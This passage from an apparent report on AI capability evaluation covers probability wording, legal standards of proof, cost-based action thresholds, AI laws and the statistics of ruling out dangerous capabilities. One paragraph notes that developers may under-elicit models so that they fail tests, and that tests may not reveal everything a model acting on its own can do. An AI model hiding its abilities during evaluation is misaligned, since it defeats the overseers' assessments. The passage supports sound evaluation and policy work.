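Readers might not take it that way. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials to match common expressions to percentages from 0 to 100, in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Likely" passed easily, with 83% of analysts putting it between 60% and 80%. "Believe" failed, with only 55% of analysts close to its most common value of 70%, and "possibly" and "could" failed too. The policy officials also tended to give lower numbers than the analysts for the same words, so they would tend to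 read a warning as less probable than the analysts meant. Wark ran the survey informally and could not exclude collusion within offices, but collusion probably doesn't explain such a wide gap between "likely" and "possibly".

### Official scales

Kent never persuaded his colleagues to print his chart in every estimate. Official scales came later, in some cases after serious mistakes. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the 2003 war, was a false alarm. The National Intelligence University lists it among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty.

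ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the current American scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a British equivalent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a third scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

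| Scale | "Unlikely" | Around the middle | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 20–40% ("probably not") | 40–60% ("chances about even") | 63–87% ("probable") |
| Wark's survey | 10–30% | 40–60% ("may") | 60–80% |
| IPCC, from Mastrandrea and colleagues | 0–33% | 33–66% ("about as likely as not") | 66–100% |
| US intelligence, from ODNI | 20–45% | 45–55% ("roughly even chance") | 55–80% |
| British intelligence, from the UK government | about 25–35% | about 40% to just under 50% ("realistic possibility") | about 55–75% |

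The evaluator's credence that the model meets the threshold rose to 43% after it passed her race-condition test. An American intelligence analyst would call that "unlikely", a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", and a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". All three terms describe the same credence, but the American one sounds reassuring and the British one sounds like a warning.

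The IPCC's terms also overlap, unlike those of the intelligence agencies. An IPCC author can call a 95% chance "likely" because the word sets only a minimum, whereas an American intelligence analyst who writes "likely" also means that the chance is no higher than about 80%. Anyone who uses the word in a capability threshold would need to specify which convention applies.

All three bodies separate likelihood from confidence, which is how good the evidence behind the estimate is. Two evaluators might both put the chance of a dangerous capability at 70%, one after months of testing and the other after an afternoon. The second evaluator's estimate should change much more when new evidence arrives. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that "about as likely as not" should never be used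 to express a lack of knowledge, so an evaluator who has run no tests shouldn't write 50% simply because she has no idea.

Assigning numbers to words like "likely" doesn't settle every question about their meaning or use, even among specialists. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, notes that IPCC scientists calculate likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. He concludes that the words express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim under some scoring method, which is less than a credence. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, doubts that American analysts often consult their scale, and recalls debates over whether to use "likely" or "very likely" when the choice would have made no difference to the reader.

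### What readers think the words mean

An official scale helps only if readers use it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few reworded so that "unlikely" phrases appeared as often as "likely" ones. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

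Some volunteers received no guidance. Others could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's table of meanings. The rest saw a range of numbers beside each phrase, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one within it.

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
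| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

On average, the volunteers interpreted "likely" about as the IPCC intended, but they took the more extreme phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50%. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median interpretation of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the maximum the IPCC intended. If people read AI reports in the same way, a developer who calls a dangerous capability "very unlikely" may leave half its readers thinking the chance is 33% or higher.

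Averages also hide how much people differed. Without guidance, 8% of volunteers gave a range for "likely" that lay entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 16% when the table was one click away. Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official ranges, down from 53%.

The participants were campus volunteers recruited by advertisement, and they read sentences about the climate, so the results may not apply to regulators reading findings about AI. But laypeople in 24 countries have since shown the same tendency to interpret such phrases as closer to 50%, so it seems fairly general. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range with every phrase, for example 60–85% for "likely", and to let authors narrow it to, say, 65–75% where the evidence allows. AI developers could do this with little effort.

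Putting a number on a probability doesn't make a vague event clearer. The volunteers in the experiment gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspect that the vagueness of the event affected how people read the probability, though they acknowledge that the two sentences also differed in other ways. They recommend defining the event first and using probability words only for clear events. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity refers to flaws in "many" hardened systems, so two people could both be 80% sure that a model meets it and still disagree about what the model can do.

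### How sure a court has to be

Courts also decide on incomplete evidence, and they demand more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. In most American civil cases, a claimant must show only that the claim is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. Some civil cases with heavier consequences, such as confining someone to a psychiatric hospital, require clear and convincing evidence, which judges usually explain as showing that the claim is highly probable. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges mostly refuse to put a number on this, though commentators often suggest 90% or 95%.

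Police need much less evidence to take milder steps. An American officer can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, which may mean a probability well below 50% but does require specific facts about that person. Even this is stricter than "cannot be ruled out", which requires no facts.

Emergency planners come closer to acting on possibility alone. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk enters the British government's national security risk assessment if there is a "credible possibility" of it happening within two years, which generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. Another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes a national assessment that included natural hazards and accidents with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, roughly the same annual rate. For deliberate attacks, officials instead required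 credible intelligence that someone had the intent and the capability. These thresholds are low, but they only determine what officials plan for, and planning costs little compared with a pandemic.

A law can require proof beyond reasonable doubt and still apply to a model that only possibly has a dangerous capability, because the standard of proof sets how sure a court must be, not what it must be sure of. For example, a statute could require safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out such a capability. The state might then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer's tests were too weak to rule it out, even if the model has only a 10% chance of having it.

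### Choosing a trigger from the costs of error

All these standards can be understood as answers to one problem, which has a simple solution if someone is willing to state the costs. Let p be the credence that a model has a dangerous capability. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as delay, lost sales and useful requests that the model refuses for no good reason. Let M be the cost of a miss. A developer that applies safeguards can expect a loss of (1 − p) × F, because the safeguards are wasted only if the capability is absent. A developer that does nothing can expect a loss of p × M. Safeguards are the better choice when

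p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

This is Kaur's cut-off, converted from odds to a probability. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or a little under 5%. Imagine 100 models that each have a 5% chance of being dangerous. Leaving them all without safeguards would lead to about five misses, which are as bad as 100 false alarms. Applying safeguards to all of them would cause about 95 false alarms, which is slightly better, even though nearly all the safeguards would be unnecessary.

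The rule also shows how bad a false alarm must be, relative to a miss, to justify a "likely" standard. Holding off until the credence reaches 55%, the bottom of the American range for "likely", makes sense only if a false alarm is at least 1.2 times as bad as a miss. Holding off until the IPCC's 66% makes sense only if it is nearly twice as bad. That would be an odd view of a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but treating false alarms as worse than misses is normal in criminal law. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the trigger for convicting is 10/11, or 91%, which is close to the usual guesses about reasonable doubt. When both errors are equally bad, as in an ordinary lawsuit over money, the trigger is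 50%.

The evaluator in the race-condition example began with a credence of 20%. If the capability were dangerous and a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, she should apply safeguards before running any test. She should keep them if the model passes, which raises her credence to 43%, but could drop them if it fails, which lowers her credence to 3%. If she waited until the capability was more likely than not, she would not apply safeguards in any of these cases.

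M is the expected harm from a miss, which is less than the harm from a catastrophe because a capable model released without safeguards won't necessarily cause one. If it would do so once in 50 times, M is a fiftieth of the catastrophe's harm. M should also include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent half of it, a ratio of 20 becomes 10, and the trigger rises to 9%.

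Each precaution has its own trigger, since some cause much greater losses than others if they prove unnecessary. Suppose that a miss causes a loss of 400 units, and that a developer considers three precautions separately, any of which would prevent the harm. Monitoring users causes a loss of 4 units if it proves unnecessary, so its trigger is about 1%. Limiting access to vetted customers causes a loss of 20, so its trigger is about 5%. Withholding the model causes a loss of 200 and is worth doing only above 33%. The same developer could therefore reasonably start monitoring because of a remote possibility, but require something closer to "likely" before abandoning a release.

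### What AI laws actually require

A law on dangerous AI also has to specify what the probability refers to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) separates capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the combined likelihood and severity of harm. Risk is closer to what people care about, but it is hard to estimate because AI, unlike aviation, has no long record of failures. The Forum does not say how to determine whether a model has crossed either kind of threshold, and legislators mostly have not either.

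The strictest attempt to fill the gap was the first version of California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener proposed in February 2024. It set out duties for developers of very large models. A developer was exempt from most of them only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a "hazardous capability" or might come close to one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for changes to the model after training. This put the burden of proof on the developer, so weak evidence counted against it. Hazardous capabilities included enabling mass-casualty weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, if these would be significantly harder to bring about without the model.

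Wiener's later drafts required "reasonable assurance" that the capability was absent, and then dropped both the exemption and the term "hazardous capability". By August, the bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an "unreasonable risk" that a model would cause or materially enable critical harm. Reasonable care, an old standard from negligence law, concerns what the developer does rather than what the model can do. A developer could release a model with a dangerous capability and still comply if its precautions were good enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

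The change helped developers, but it didn't necessarily raise the probability at which they had to act. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. If the harm is 20 times as costly as the precaution, the precaution is required once the probability exceeds 5%. This is almost the same threshold as F/(F + M), and differs slightly because Hand counted the cost of the precaution even when it turned out to be needed. The change was mainly in who had to prove what. Under the first draft, the developer had to rule out the capability to win its exemption, while under the last, the state would have had to persuade a court that the developer had been careless.

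The laws that followed combine capability, risk and foreseeability in different ways.

| Text | Capability | Risk | What is foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first version (2024) | Duties apply unless the developer can exclude a "hazardous capability" | Not the trigger | Developers must allow for later changes to the model |
| SB 1047, final version (2024, vetoed) | Developers assess whether a model is "reasonably capable" of critical harm | No release at an "unreasonable risk" | Implied by the duty of reasonable care |
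| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers publish how they assess whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" | "Catastrophic risk" is the central term | The risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Not the trigger | No deployment at an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Harm by other people counts only if their conduct was reasonably foreseeable |
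| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (2024 and 2025) | "High-impact capabilities" bring a model under the rules | Developers go ahead only if they find the "systemic risk" acceptable | Systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harmful effects |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" sets a minimum probability, and a 2% chance of a thousand deaths could well be material. The law also doesn't set the level of confidence at which a developer must conclude that a model has a dangerous capability. Large developers write their own thresholds and must publish and follow them, so the thresholds the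 state can enforce are as vague as those in the companies' frameworks.

New York's legislature initially went further and voted to ban deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought most of the text close to SB 53. Neither state now has a general rule that stops a release because a model likely has a capability, or because nobody has ruled it out.

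Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It is up to the developer to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Training computation is a crude indicator, since a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one, but the developer and the regulator can both calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

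The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds detail for models that pose systemic risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) quotes a draft from December 2024 that already called for "conditions under which further development and deployment" would not proceed. Under the final version, from July 2025, signatories define tiers of risk mainly by what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability. They may continue only if they judge the risk acceptable with that margin included. Of the texts now in force, this one comes closest to requiring action on a capability that nobody has demonstrated. But the signatory chooses the size of the margin, subject to review by the EU's AI Office, and the Code sets no minimum credence.

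### Waiting for "likely" or acting on "possible"

The best reason to wait until a capability is likely is that a developer required to rule out every possible capability could never finish, because a model's failure on tests can't prove that it lacks a capability. Critics can also lower the threshold as far as they like by imagining a larger disaster. If M is a million times F, a credence of one in a million is enough to restrict a model, and nobody can measure credences that small. A regulator could then justify almost any restriction while appearing to follow a formula.

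Needless restrictions also harm people. A model that finds software flaws helps people fix them, and a developer that withholds it may leave those flaws for attackers to find. The Iraq estimate shows that F can be enormous when the response to a suspected capability is drastic. Defenders of a low trigger tend to assume that a false alarm delays a company by a few weeks and loses it some revenue. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring or a staged release, but not for every response.

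However, waiting for proof may mean waiting until the harm has happened. Nobody can retrieve a model's weights after strangers have copied them, and a developer can't wait for a successful bioweapon to confirm that its model helps people build one. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with margins of safety, and want developers and governments to err on the side of safety while data are scarce. The cost rule supports this approach when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. It doesn't support acting whenever a capability is literally possible, because that is true of every untested model, even a very weak one. If lawmakers mean a 5% or 1% probability, the law should state the number, or at least require specific evidence, as the British planners did for deliberate attacks.

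Requiring that a capability be "likely" before acting seems justified only for the most drastic responses, such as permanently abandoning a model. For precautions that a developer can lift later, requiring "likely" means assuming that a false alarm is worse than a miss, and few supporters of the standard would defend that assumption if they had to state it.

The choice between the standards matters most when there is no evidence either way. The model then goes without safeguards if the state has to prove that it is dangerous, but keeps them if the developer has to prove that it is safe. Under the cost rule, the starting credence determines the outcome, and it is easy to manipulate. If the trigger is 5%, a developer that starts at 2% needs no safeguards, while a regulator that starts at 20% requires them. The EU's presumption avoids some of this argument by fixing the starting position publicly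 and in advance.

The burden of proof also affects whether anyone looks for evidence. Suppose everyone agrees on the evaluator's starting credence of 20%. If the state must show that the capability is more likely than not, the developer is already free to release, so a test could only hurt its case. If the developer must get the credence below 5%, it has good reason to run the test, because the credence would fall to 3% if the model failed. The developer also has the model, computing power and staff, so it can produce the evidence more cheaply than a regulator.

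A developer that benefits when its model fails a capability test may not try very hard to get the model to pass. It may report a failure as if it justified a credence of only 3% that the model has the capability, when poor elicitation means the credence should fall only to 15%. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. These assumptions include that elicitation was adequate and that the test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous ones. For high-risk systems, the paper proposes that development should not continue unless the experts judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

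This puts the burden of proof on developers, who have the most information, but the standard is strict. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. They are fairly hopeful about misuse by people, where evaluators may have better access to the model than an attacker does. For harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, they see no clear way to show that the tests drew out everything it can do. Under their rule, a developer of a high-risk model who cannot show this could not proceed, even if the model had failed every test for dangerous capabilities.

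## What repeated trials can and cannot show

When a model fails every attempt at a task, the number of failures limits how high its success rate can plausibly be. Evaluators can calculate this limit exactly if the success rate stays constant and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. Real tests often break these conditions, but the simple case shows how many attempts a test needs before failing all of them is good evidence that the model lacks the capability.

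### How much a run of failures rules out

If a model repairs a race condition with probability p on each attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. At a p of 50%, five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, so five failures are already fairly strong evidence that the model repairs fewer than half of all race conditions. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p under which the observed run of failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is:

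upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the bound is about 14%, so the model might still succeed in one attempt out of seven. To show that the rate is below 1%, evaluators need 299 failures in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 5% and 0.99^298 is just over. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n after n failures. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when the success rate p is small. Kaur credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing the bound.

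The 95% confidence attached to such a bound means that evaluators who always calculate it this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. This confidence isn't a credence, which also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. An evaluator who initially considered every success rate equally probable would, after 20 failures, have a credence of 95% that the rate is below 13.3%. The two approaches nearly agree here, but they would differ more for an evaluator with strong evidence from earlier models.

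An upper bound of this kind applies only to the conditions of the test, so it is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart's view that tests can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Another thousand attempts by GPT-4 Turbo with its original, weaker tools would have measured its low score more precisely, but wouldn't have shown how much better it could do with good ones.

### Small success rates and repeated attempts

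Even at a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

| Failures in a row, with no successes | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

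Retrying helps an attacker only if attempts take little time and money, failures do little damage, and the attacker can recognise a success. Someone looking for a software exploit can run each candidate on a private copy of the target and see at once whether it works. A novice following instructions for making a pathogen may spend weeks on each attempt and still not know whether it worked. A 1% success rate per attempt is therefore much more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology.

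To show that an attacker's overall chance of success is low, evaluators need many more trials than the attacker has attempts. After n trials that all fail, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − 0.05^(m/n). For that bound to stay below 10%, n must be about 28 times m. If an attacker can make 10,000 attempts, evaluators would need about 284,000 trials, all of them failures.

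The same arithmetic applies to accidents. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a task on which the most capable model tested caused irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs and passed in the other 27. An auditor who ran the task once would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Even 32 runs place the true rate somewhere between 5.3% and 32.8%. If the true rate were 5.3%, ten runs would show no damage 58% of the time.

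A test that finds no harmful output does little to distinguish between very low rates of harm. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output at some rate and that it does so at half that rate, and considers a test of 520 prompts that finds no harm. If the higher rate is 1%, the result cuts the odds in favour of that rate to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the higher rate is 0.1%, it cuts them by less than a quarter. Even a test of 100,000 prompts that finds no harm can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

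Kaur recommends better procedures over more prompts. In one invented example, a skilled team draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failure by that team is as informative as about 4,400 harmless replies in a test of whether a model's rate of harmful replies is 0.1% or 0.05%. This supports expert testing only if someone has measured the team's success rate on both kinds of model. If the team succeeded with 90% of both, its failure would provide no evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

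### Testing for absence

In an ordinary scientific test, researchers assume that there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. If they don't find enough, they report "no significant difference", which people easily misread as evidence that there is no effect. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the assumption. Evaluators choose a success rate p₀ that would be unacceptable, assume that the model succeeds at least that often, and reject this assumption only if the model succeeds too rarely to be consistent with it. The test is one-sided because only a low number of successes counts against the assumption.

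A test of whether a model's success rate is below p₀ has an error rate, usually 5%, which is the chance of clearing a model whose success rate is exactly p₀. It also has power, which is the chance of clearing a model whose success rate really is below p₀. With twenty trials and a p₀ of 1%, the test has no power. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all twenty trials 82% of the time, so even zero successes, the best possible result, could not clear a model.

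Power can be poor in larger tests too. With a p₀ of 10%, evaluators can clear a model after 29 failures in a row, but a model with a true rate of 2% has only a 56% chance of failing all 29 trials. If evaluators instead run 46 trials and allow one success, the power rises to 77%, and the extra trials keep the error rate just under 5%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments were widespread in research on language processing, and noted that their statistically significant results are more likely to be exaggerated. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also often small. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recent flaws in V8, and if Astra had failed on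 all 20, a success rate of 14% would still have been plausible.

Evaluators can save trials by checking the results as they go. In a sequential probability ratio test, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt to this problem, they update a likelihood ratio after each attempt and stop once it is high or low enough. To compare a success rate of 10% with one of 2%, they multiply the ratio by 5 after a success and by about 0.92 after a failure. If they accept an error rate of about 5% in each direction, they stop when the ratio reaches 19 or 1/19. They would reach the lower limit after 35 failures in a row, or the upper limit after two successes in the first five attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that sequential testing needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

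A developer has to fix the stopping limits in advance. Otherwise, it could keep testing until it happened to see 299 failures in a row, which would take about 1,900 attempts on average with a model that succeeds 1% of the time. If it then reported only those 299, the model's success rate would appear to be below 1%.

Testing for several capabilities creates a similar problem. If a model is exactly at the unacceptable rate for ten capabilities, ten independent tests with 5% error rates have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests is allowed an error rate of 0.5%. Showing a rate below 1% then takes 528 failures per capability instead of 299.

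Simes's method is less strict. For each of the ten capabilities, evaluators calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing so few successes if the model were at the unacceptable rate. They then rank the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. In its basic form, the method can establish only that the model falls short of that rate on at least one capability, not which one.

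*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and recommends reporting corrected and uncorrected results together. This is compatible with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's advice because the two papers start from opposite assumptions. A stricter test misses more dangers if evaluators assume that a model is harmless until they find significant evidence of danger, but fewer if they assume that it is dangerous until they find significant evidence that it isn't.

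*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes equivalence tests for experiments that measure uplift. Suppose 20 of 50 people complete a task with a model's help and 15 of 50 complete it without. The difference of 10 percentage points isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with the model doing anything from lowering the success rate by about 9 points to raising it by about 29. In an equivalence test, researchers decide beforehand how large an uplift would matter, say 10 points, and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger, which these data don't.

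### Related tasks, small samples and selected results

Many tests contain groups of related questions, and a model that gets one right will probably get the others in its group right too. The simple formula for the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, treats every question as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. DROP is therefore only about as informative as a test with a ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, which consists of the same mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

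The problem is worse when evaluators repeat the same tasks. If a model fails 15 times on each of 20 race conditions, its 300 failures don't show that it repairs fewer than 1% of race conditions in general. It might reliably repair 14% of them and never repair the rest. About 5% of the time, a random sample of 20 would then include none that it can repair, and in that case more attempts on the same 20 would never succeed. The bound is therefore still 14%, the same as after one failure on each.

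Repetition reduces the error caused by the model's own randomness. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but even unlimited repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds. To reduce it further, evaluators need new questions. They can also gain precision by comparing two models on the same questions, because some of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. This is useful if they have already ruled out a capability in an older model and want to know whether a new one is stronger.

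Published error bars often omit some of this uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

Miller's basic formulas also assume a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that this makes them unsuitable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The usual standard error for a success rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the measured rate and n is the number of attempts. If a model fails all 20 attempts, the measured rate and the standard error are both zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 20 failures were enough to be certain that the true rate is zero.

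Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for counts of successes. For 0 successes in 20 trials, both run from 0% to about 16%. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval reaches 17% and tends to be wider than necessary. All three upper limits are higher than the earlier bound of 14% because the intervals are two-sided, which leaves only half of the 5% error for the upper end. For groups of related tasks, Miller's correction also fails when the sample is small, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods.

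The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed such a method. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical model that simultaneously estimates an overall success rate, a rate for each field, and a rate for each task within a field. When a task has few attempts, the model also uses results from similar tasks, which moves the task's estimate towards their average. The estimate moves less when the task has more attempts. *HiBayES* recommends this method for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results each.

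Their method also gives a better way to compare a score with a threshold. They question calling a model harmless if it scores 24.9% on a test with a 25% threshold and risky if it scores 25.1%. If the test has 1,000 independent questions and all true rates are treated as equally probable beforehand, the chance that the true rate exceeds 25% is about 48% for the first score and 54% for the second. The evidence is almost the same, so anyone applying a cost rule would treat the two models alike.

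Borrowing information across tasks can understate a dangerous capability. If an AI model fails at almost every hacking task but succeeds at one unusual kind, a hierarchical model may lower the estimate for that kind, as if some of the successes were luck. Evaluators who care most about an AI model's best skill should also look at the individual results.

No statistical method makes up for kinds of task that the test omits. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats the result of an evaluation as the highest level of danger that any of its tests detects, and shows that this result is biased downwards where tests are insensitive or missing. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) studies when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of them. If the tasks come from several environments,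 the number of trials needed depends on a statistical measure of how much those environments differ.

Evaluators can also overestimate a model's success rate by trying many prompts and tools and reporting the best result. If ten set-ups all have a true success rate of 20% and evaluators try each on 20 tasks, the best score will average about 34% because of luck. Evaluators are right to search for the best set-up, since attackers will too, but they should then measure its success rate on new tasks. This problem doesn't arise when the best score is zero, because then every set-up scored zero.

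### Estimating rare successes from partial progress

If a model succeeds too rarely for evaluators to observe it directly, they can try to calculate its success rate from how far it gets. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways of doing this in 2024. In the milestone method, evaluators divide a task into stages that the model must complete in order. They start the model at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates:

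P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(last stage, given all earlier stages)

A model that completes each of four stages 20% of the time will complete the whole task in 0.16% of attempts. Evaluators would need 625 full attempts, on average, to see one success. With 100 attempts at each stage, they would see about 20 successes per stage and could multiply the four success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task fairly well.

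The expert best-of-N method is for tasks that the model can't complete even in stages. At each step the model produces several possible actions, which evaluators rank by the probability the model assigns them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems useful. The model would have been less likely to succeed alone if the expert has to look further down the list, so the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)) when the expert picks the action in position i. This factor is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

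Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks that models could complete often enough for direct measurement. They mostly used GPT-4o and ran 100 full attempts per task and 100 attempts per milestone. When they counted a full attempt as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the measured rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on just one task. The method's estimates were consistently too low when they counted any correct final answer, as a real user would, and the measured rate then fell outside the interval on seven tasks.

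The models sometimes reached the answer by a route that the milestones didn't include. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a fairly fixed order of steps, which should have favoured the method. So the error may well be larger for tasks such as hacking, which offer many routes. The study covered only ten tasks and two older models, but the cause of the error doesn't depend on the model.

The best-of-N method did worse. Its estimates were too low throughout and had little relation to the models' actual success rates. This is because the formula halves the estimate at every step, even when the expert accepts the model's first suggestion. A model whose first suggestion was right at all ten steps of a task would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, although it might complete the task almost every time. Evaluators can still use the method to find where a model needs help, but they can't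 use its estimate to rule out a capability.

A milestone estimate also applies to a single attempt, but an attacker may make many. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk then depends on how much progress is lost after a failure. If a model has a 5% chance of passing each of four stages and must start again from the first stage after every failure, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing within 20 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If it keeps completed stages, it needs only four successes in 20 attempts, and the chance rises to about 1 in 63.

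Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to one of Phuong's results. Two early Gemini models had failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones in a task that involved implementing a research paper, and Phuong and colleagues had put the chance of completing the task in one trial below 1 in 2,700. From these 40 failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts a model could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the model back to the start, the answer is at least 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer calculation. If the model keeps its progress, the answer is only 10. Much of hacking seems closer to the second case, because an intruder who gains access to one machine can often keep it while trying to reach the next.

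These figures assume that no hidden factor affects several stages at once. Suppose a model always completes both of two stages if it starts with the right idea, and otherwise completes neither. If it has that idea in 10% of attempts, it completes both stages in 10% of attempts, but multiplying the two 10% success rates would give 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also point out that a model might perform differently at a stage it has reached by itself than at one evaluators have prepared for it. Their limits therefore depend on assumptions that the test data can't confirm.

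### When scoring matters more than sampling

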